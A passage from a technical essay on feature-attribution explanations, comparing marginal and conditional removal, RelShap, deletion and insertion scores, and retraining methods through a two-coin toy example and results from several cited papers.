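| Conditional removal (estimated) | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

Only RelShap ranked age first every time, however large the added amount was. But the program misbehaved only on inputs that broke the rule, so RelShap was certain to avoid them. It would not protect against misbehavior on inputs that are very unlikely but break no rule, such as an 18-year-old with a huge history of transactions.

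Marginal removal often broke rules across nine datasets. In those without the additional constraints, it violated at least one dependency between columns for 64% to 74% of feature sets on average. Switching to RelShap typically replaced about one of the three highest-ranked features. These results show that the choice matters in practice, but Lee and colleagues leave it to a future user study to test whether the new explanations serve people better.

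The RelShap paper describes its method as independent of the dispute between true to the model and true to the data. For the glued coins, however, its result is true to the data. Each coin determines the other, so enforcing both rules gives $(1/4, 1/4)$. A one-way rule can have the same effect. In one of the paper's worked examples, the first feature runs from 1 to 8 and the second is half of the first, rounded up. Suppose the program returns only the second feature, which is 4 for the explained input and 2.5 on average. Marginal removal gives the second feature the whole difference of 1.5. By the paper's formulas, RelShap gives each feature 0.75, although the program ignores the first.

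Rules that software finds in the data need checking as well. In a table where no two people have exactly the same income, income "determines" every other column. Keeping income would then restore the whole row being explained, the same fault that made row matching useless for continuous data. RelShap lets users inspect the rules and remove bad ones, and its developers warn that false rules can appear in a small dataset.

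### Reporting two numbers

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, don't try to settle the dispute with a single number. They split each conditional attribution into a part for the model and a part for the dependence between features, much as Heskes and colleagues split causal Shapley values. When feature $i$ joins the kept set $S$, the halfway point is now

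$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}},\, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

This version conditions on the kept features instead of setting them, so it needs no causal graph. The *model part* is $h - v(S)$, and the *dependence part* is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - h$, each averaged with the usual Shapley weights.

Michiels and colleagues give two settings in which the same kind of program calls for different explanations. In court, the program predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record and doesn't use race, which is correlated with the record. The defendant should be able to see that race has no direct effect. In a hospital, the program predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and doesn't use obesity. The patient may still want to know that obesity is linked to the prediction through heart rate. An explanation that shows both the direct effect and the part due to dependence can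 serve both people. But the dependence part measures association, so it doesn't show that losing weight would lower the patient's risk.

For the glued coins at $(1,1)$, the split looks like this:

| Program | Part | Coin 1 | Coin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Model | 1/4 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | Dependence | 0 | 1/4 |
| $k$ | Model | 2.5 | 0 |
| $k$ | Dependence | −2.25 | 1/4 |

For the program $x_1$, the table correctly shows that coin 2 matters only through coin 1. Michiels and colleagues prove that the model part of an unused feature is always zero. But coin 1's model part differs from its marginal attribution, which would be the full 1/2. Coin 1's model part also shrinks as the analyst lists more copies of the coin, as conditional attributions do.

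The rows for $k$ show two further limits. First, a model part of zero does not prove that a program ignores a feature. Coin 2 has a model part of zero, but changing it from 1 to 0 while coin 1 shows 1 raises the output from 1 to 10. Second, each coin's two parts still add up to 1/4, but the 2.5 and the −2.25 both come from running $k$ on $(1,0)$, an input the coins never produce.

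## What a deletion score means under each view

The impossible input $(1,0)$ is also a problem when testing an explanation. A deletion score depends on a removal rule, just as the attributions do, and the two rules can differ. For example, in their loan test, Chen and colleagues deleted features by setting them to their means, which favoured the marginal ranking.

### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

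Let $T_k$ be the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest. The *deletion curve* plots the value function with those features removed, $v(N \setminus T_k)$, against $k$. The *insertion curve* starts with every feature removed, restores the highest-ranked ones first, and plots $v(T_k)$ against $k$, so a good explanation makes it rise early. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which compares explanations of image classifiers, subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

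Researchers who work with text often use two related scores, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(T_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the top-ranked features are removed, and a higher value counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, so a lower value is better.

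Both scores depend on the number of features removed and the measure of the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) masks one to five tokens (words or pieces of words) in short texts and 1% to 5% of tokens in long ones, then averages the results. It measures the output as the logarithm of the probability of the model's answer, so a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.09 counts the same as one from 0.01 to 0.001.

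### Deleting two coins

For the program $f = x_1$ at the input $(1,1)$, deleting the first coin lowers the output by 1 if the replacement is zero and by 1/2 on average under marginal removal. Under conditional removal the output stays the same, because the second coin still shows 1 and the first has to match it. Deleting the second coin does not change the output under any of the three rules.

The right ranking for this program puts the first coin highest. The table shows the deletion curves for both possible rankings and for $k$, the model that matches $x_1$ on every real toss but returns 10 on $(1,0)$.

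| Removal rule | $x_1$, coin 1 first | $x_1$, coin 2 first | $k$, coin 1 first | $k$, coin 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 10, 0 |
| Marginal | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 5.5, 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1/2 |

Adding up the total fall after each deletion gives a marginal score of 1 for the right ranking of $x_1$ and 1/2 for the wrong one. The conditional score is 1/2 for both rankings, so a conditional test can't distinguish them.

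The conditional attributions, $(1/4, 1/4)$, also rank the two coins equally. Under the marginal test, with the tie broken at random, they score 3/4 on average, while the marginal attributions score 1. This gap arises because the test uses a different removal rule from the conditional attributions, so it isn't evidence against the conditional explanation.

Conditional comprehensiveness and conditional sufficiency are both 0 for either coin alone, so neither coin is necessary for predicting the output and either one is enough. Someone who reported only comprehensiveness would conclude that both coins are useless, while someone who reported only sufficiency would conclude that each is as good as the whole input.

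For $k$, deleting the second coin raises the output to 10 if the coin is replaced with zero, and to 5.5 on average with marginal removal. But deleting the first coin first gives the same curves for $k$ as for $x_1$, because that order never produces $(1,0)$. A deletion curve for $n$ features uses only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible feature sets, so a curve that looks right is weak evidence that the model behaves well on the other sets.

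### What one can conclude from a fall

Under baseline or marginal removal, a deletion score is the effect of a particular edit on a particular model's output. An auditor can use it to say that this program's output drops by 1/2, on average, when the first entry comes from a random row instead of the applicant's file. This is true even if no real applicant could have the edited file.

Under conditional removal, the fall is

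$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_{\text{rest}} = x_{\text{rest}}\big]$$

Under the true-to-the-data view, a deletion score is the gap between the model's output and the best guess someone could make from the remaining features. It measures how much information about the output was lost. A hospital that wants to know which tests it could skip and still predict the model's output needs this score rather than the marginal one.

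Under all three rules, a change in the output shows that the model uses at least one of the features deleted so far. If it ignored them all, no choice of replacements could change the output. This holds even for conditional removal, which gives unused features credit in Shapley values, because that credit arises only once other features are missing. For example, in the second step of the conditional curve for $x_1$, deleting the second coin lowers the output from 1 to 1/2 although the program never reads that coin. So under conditional removal, a fall at one step doesn't show that the model uses the feature deleted at that step.

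Under every removal rule, a feature that the model uses can still score 0, so a score of 0 is poor evidence that the model ignores a feature. The program reads only the first coin, yet that coin's conditional score is 0. With zeros as replacements, deleting the first coin at the input $(0,0)$ just replaces a 0 with a 0. Under marginal removal, increases and decreases in the output can cancel.

A rise in the output is also ambiguous. For $k$, it comes from an impossible input. But if a patient has alarming symptoms and one reassuring blood test, removing the test should raise the predicted risk under any removal rule, including conditional removal, which uses only realistic patients.

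### Lost information or unfamiliar input

People often test how a model responds to a changed input and then draw conclusions about the information in the data. They black out part of a photograph, see the classifier's confidence drop, and conclude that the blacked-out part held the evidence. Sara Hooker and colleagues objected to this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A classifier that has never seen a black rectangle in a photograph may fail because the image is unfamiliar, so the drop alone doesn't show how much of the failure is due to lost information.

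Their remedy, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training images as well, trains a new model on the result and measures its accuracy. The new model is then tested on the kind of images it was trained on. But on the glued coins, ROAR gives the first coin a zero because the new model uses the second coin instead. The retraining that Hooker and Mentch recommend also gives the first coin a zero, for the same reason.

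Retraining can also let the model infer the label from the shape of the deleted region. Suppose an explanation of the handwritten digit 1 always blacks out a single upright stroke. The new model can learn that an upright black region means 1, even though every pixel of the digit is gone. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) credit Rong and colleagues with identifying this problem, and add that ROAR needs a new model for every explanation method under test.

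### The edit caused the drop

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry about unfamiliar inputs but reject Sara Hooker's argument for it. For one trained model, they write, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the drop. The model might have responded differently if its training data had included such inputs, but then it would have been a different model.

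Defenders of marginal removal say something close to this about $k$, and as a point about causes it's hard to dispute. But it doesn't justify inferring lost information from the drop. Replacing the second coin with 0 caused $k$ to return 10, yet nobody lost any information about a real toss.

Hase and colleagues think the deeper problem is that readers misunderstand the scores. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, they call an explanation *socially misaligned* when it conveys a different kind of information than people expect. People expect a feature's importance to reflect what the model learned about that feature from data. But on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain: the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and the *model prior*, the tendencies built into the model before it sees the data.

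One example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, we replace it with a mask token and compare the outputs. The mask token is the same for every word and never appeared in training. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 95% chance of being positive. If one training run happens to give the mask token 90%, the importance of "superb" is 0.05. If another run gives the mask token 20%, the importance is 0.75, even though the two models may have learned exactly the same thing about "superb".

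This argument is stronger than Sara Hooker's because Hase and colleagues accept that the score correctly describes the model. But their argument rests on a claim about readers, and they support it by pointing to how people usually describe these explanations. They didn't ask any readers. An auditor who knows that the score is the effect of swapping in a mask token won't misread it. The complaint is about calling the number "importance", and a clearer label would address part of it.

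### Training on inputs with missing words

Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words from text. The first four are replacing a word with the mask token, setting its internal vector to zeros, cutting it out and closing the gap, and stopping the model's attention mechanism from using it. The fifth, which they call *marginalize*, averages the model's predictions over replacement words that another language model generates. Despite its name, it approximates conditional removal, because the replacements depend on the remaining words.

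They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured accuracy. Every method replaced the same words, so differences in accuracy had to come from the replacements. Masking the word or hiding it from attention did best. Replacing a word's vector with zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than using the mask token for BERT on film reviews, and averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points below the best method.

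The poor result for suggested words is another sign of how inaccurate estimates of conditional removal can be. If the classifier and the suggestions had been perfect, no other method could have been more accurate.

They propose including such inputs in training. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label and a random 50% to 95% of its words removed. This raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the four replacement methods they tried it with. They left out the averaging method because it required too much computation. On complete inputs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

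The scores of explanations changed as well. These are the results for the sentence-pair task, in percentage points of the model's confidence, averaged over several numbers of removed words:

| Explanation method | Sufficiency, standard model | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, standard model | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
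| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

The last two methods try many sets of words and keep the one that scores best. On sufficiency, Anchors scored better than LIME for the standard models but worse for the retrained ones. Random search could find a few words that made a standard model slightly more confident than the complete text did, but for a retrained model, even its best sets lowered confidence by 15 points. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, random search's comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 for the standard model to 31.6 for the retrained one. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the scores easier to optimise, because it is easier to find words whose removal makes the model's confidence extremely high or low.

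These results show that the training procedure affects the scores. They don't show how much the seed affected any one score, because the table averages over all ten seeds. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that their training removes the seed's influence.

### Which model the score describes

Retraining makes the inputs familiar to the model, but it can also change which coin the model uses. Suppose we train a model on the two coins, with a question mark in place of any missing value. Since $(?,1)$ always has the label 1 and $(?,0)$ the label 0, the model learns to use the second coin whenever the first is missing. Its deletion curve at $(1,1)$ is then 1, 1, 1/2 for both rankings, which is the conditional answer.

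The same thing happens in general, because the training rewards the model for predicting the label as well as the remaining features allow. After Hase and colleagues' training, a deletion score therefore measures the information lost instead of the effect of the edit, at least in the ideal case. This also explains why the choice of replacement nearly stopped mattering, since the model learns to treat either a mask token or a zero vector as "missing".

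The result explains the right model only if the tested model is the one used to make decisions. This is the case when a developer trains a model this way and then deploys it, as Hase and colleagues intend. Such training doesn't necessarily hurt performance. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa in a similar way and reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. But someone whose application has already been rejected needs an explanation of the model used to reject it, and a retrained version may rely on features that the original doesn't use.

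*F-Fidelity* faces this problem directly because it scores explanations with a fine-tuned copy of the model. Zheng and colleagues train the copy on inputs with random parts removed, and never delete more during the test than they removed in training. The random gaps don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak the answer as ROAR's do, and one copy can test every explanation method.

To check their scores, they made progressively noisier versions of an explanation method, so they knew the correct order in advance. Their scores recovered this order better than earlier ones did on images, text and time series. Ordinary deletion scores sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known right answer. The check shows that the new scores can detect noise, but it doesn't show that the copy uses the same features as the original. Hase and colleagues had raised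 this objection to an earlier method that scored explanations with a separate model.

A lighter correction avoids part of the problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" once someone blacks out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumour is still in plain view. They leave the network as it is and add a linear step after it,

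$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $z$ is the network's output before it becomes probabilities. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a scan with missing parts matches the network's original answer for the complete scan. Since $R$ receives nothing but the network's output, it can't make use of a feature that the network ignores. For the program that reads only the first coin, no such correction could bring in the second.

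They quantify the problem with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of frequencies differ. Here it compares how often the model predicts each class on reduced inputs and on complete ones. By this measure, the linear step often did as well as retraining or better on medical images, medical exam questions put to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and tables of patient data. The linear step also improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations for the brain scans. A model's built-in support for missing values didn't always help, and it made the skew worse on two of the tables.

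The measure somewhat overstates the problem. If 60% of scans show a tumour and somebody blacks out an entire scan, the best guess is always "tumour". This scores as a bias of 0.51, though it results purely from lost information. However, lost information doesn't explain an answer of "healthy" when the tumour is still visible.

### Eleven ways to fill in a photograph

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the choice of replacement affects deletion scores for images. They scored more than 15 explanation methods for a standard image classifier, using 11 kinds of replacement such as black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. Which method won the deletion test depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it.

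The same thing happens with a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, which follows one formula everywhere, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole explanation. Replacing $x_i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to $x_i$ shifts the output by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever $x_i$ was. Suppose the weights are $(1, 2)$ and the input is $(10, 1)$. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 10 for the first feature and 2 for the second, while adding noise changes it by an average of 1/2 for the first and 1 for the second. Both tests are correct about the model, but they rank the features differently because they make different edits.

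The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues trust it less. They measured how unlike the training data each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it. An insertion test starts from an image in which every pixel has been replaced, so the explanation that gets the network out of that state fastest scores best.

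The figure for deletion is less reassuring than it looks because the area under a deletion curve builds up while the output is still high, mostly before the deletions have had much effect. Good and bad rankings differ in where the curve drops.

A network also doesn't process the usual replacement values as missing information. Picard and colleagues found that the classifier confidently assigned a class to most images containing only replacement values, and *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that entirely black inputs can produce high confidence.

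Filling the gap with realistic content has a different drawback, which is that it can restore what the test deleted. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow first, so the test deletes it. A generative model then fills the gap with snow again, based on the rest of the picture, and the classifier's output doesn't fall. Picard and colleagues count this as a failure of the replacement, and it is one for anybody testing whether the classifier relies on snow. But if the rest of the picture implies snow, then, as with the glued coins, deleting it loses no information and a conditional score of zero is correct.

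In general, they found that the replacements that removed the most information also produced the most unfamiliar images. They instead propose computing, for each network, an image that brings the activity in its second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, and using that image as the replacement. This achieved a better balance between removing information and keeping the edited image familiar. But each network then gets its own replacement, so comparing two networks' deletion scores would also mean comparing two different edits.

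In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) tried to sort the responses that such tests add up. The method gradually reveals two versions of an image, such as the same animal on different backgrounds, starting from a blank state, and compares the outputs at every stage. If the complete images get clearly different outputs, a difference along the way counts as *evidence* when it points in the same direction as the final difference and as *contradiction* when it points in the opposite direction. If the complete images get nearly the same output, any difference along the way counts as *fragility*.

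In tests on 72 image classifiers, changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. So a large response can come mostly from half-revealed images and have little to do with the prediction for the complete image. In You's analysis, unfamiliar inputs may not explain all the fragility, since some of it could come from cases near a decision boundary or from poorly calibrated confidence.

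### Missing words in language models

The problem is potentially worse for language models, which learn to continue fluent text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, studied Gemma-2b, a small language model, in two versions. One was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and the other was the general instruction-following version, used as it came. They replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, and called the result out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original reviews. The ranges below cover three explanation methods:

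| What happened to the top-ranked words | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned | Out-of-distribution, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Cut out | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replaced by an "unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Replaced by a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Hidden from attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

For the fine-tuned model, the different replacements produced similar rankings of the explanation methods. For the instruction-following model, only the rewriting models produced rankings similar to one another. Since people mostly use language models without fine-tuning them for one task, the second column of percentages matters more in practice.

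A review full of mask tokens is equally unnatural for both versions of the model. Fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to style, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note, so the fine-tuned version gets low numbers despite the masks. That may be good enough for a deletion score, but it also shows that "out-of-distribution" here describes the model's reaction as well as the text.

The alternative score is the smallest share of words that a rewriting model has to change to reverse the prediction. On film reviews, reversing the fine-tuned model's prediction required changing about a third of the words when the best explanation method chose them, compared with about 45% when they were chosen at random. For the instruction-following model, the best methods required changing about 41%, which was barely better than chance. On news articles, no method consistently beat chance for that model.

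The rewriting model receives the opposite label as its target, so the score measures how easily someone could reverse the decision by changing those words. This would suit studies of attacks. Although the text stays fluent, the rewriting isn't conditional removal, and the score doesn't measure how much information the original words carried.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a method that was supposed to soften the problem. Instead of deleting a fixed number of words, it treats each word's attribution, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word. They found that this rewards high numbers as such. Take two explanations of a ten-word sentence that rank the words identically, one with an average attribution of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. The first keeps about eight words and the second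 about two, so the first will usually look better on sufficiency. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all the attributions $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the share to keep. Both explanations then keep the same number of words on average.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it still uses unfamiliar inputs. Every random draw sets some words' vectors to zero and leaves others unchanged, as an ordinary deletion does.

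Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running the model on the damaged text. One lets attention change in response to the missing words, which gives the model's actual output for the edited input. The other keeps attention as it was for the original text. This isolates what the words contributed to the original computation, but the result is generally not an output the model would give for any input. The score therefore measures neither the effect of editing the input nor the information lost.

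*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which grades explanations for six language models, advises comparing deletion scores only when they come from the same kind of replacement. This is necessary for any fair ranking of methods, but it doesn't help someone decide which replacement to use. A shared replacement can also still favour one method over another, as the linear example shows.

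### Deleting the same number at random

Comparing the deletion with a random one of the same size is one way to answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs without retraining. If unfamiliarity alone causes the drop, deleting random features should cause a similar drop.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) used this control on six systems that flag crimes and accidents in security footage. It represented each video as a diagram of people, actions and outcomes, removed the parts leading to an outcome, and had a generative model rebuild the video's features from what was left. This changed all six systems' scores far more than removing the same number of random parts. Both kinds of removal moved the features about equally far from the originals, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference.

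The control takes little effort, and most deletion tests could include it, but two disturbances of equal size can still differ in how unusual they are for a model. Replacing either coin in $k$'s input with zero changes one entry by 1, but only one of the two deletions produces an output of 10. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's result also depended on a training objective that pushed the encodings of complete and reduced diagrams apart. Without it, targeted and random removals had indistinguishable effects.

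Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, would abandon deletion tests. They study explanations in terms of concepts such as wheels or windows, and argue that nobody knows how to delete a concept without disturbing others or leaving the data manifold. They propose checking instead whether a simple formula built from the explanation can reproduce the model's outputs. Of the measures they tested, only theirs consistently reflected the loss of quality as they made explanations increasingly random.

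This requires no replacement, but we still have to choose between the two questions. On real tosses, a formula that uses only the second coin perfectly reproduces the output of the program $x_1$, although the program never reads that coin.
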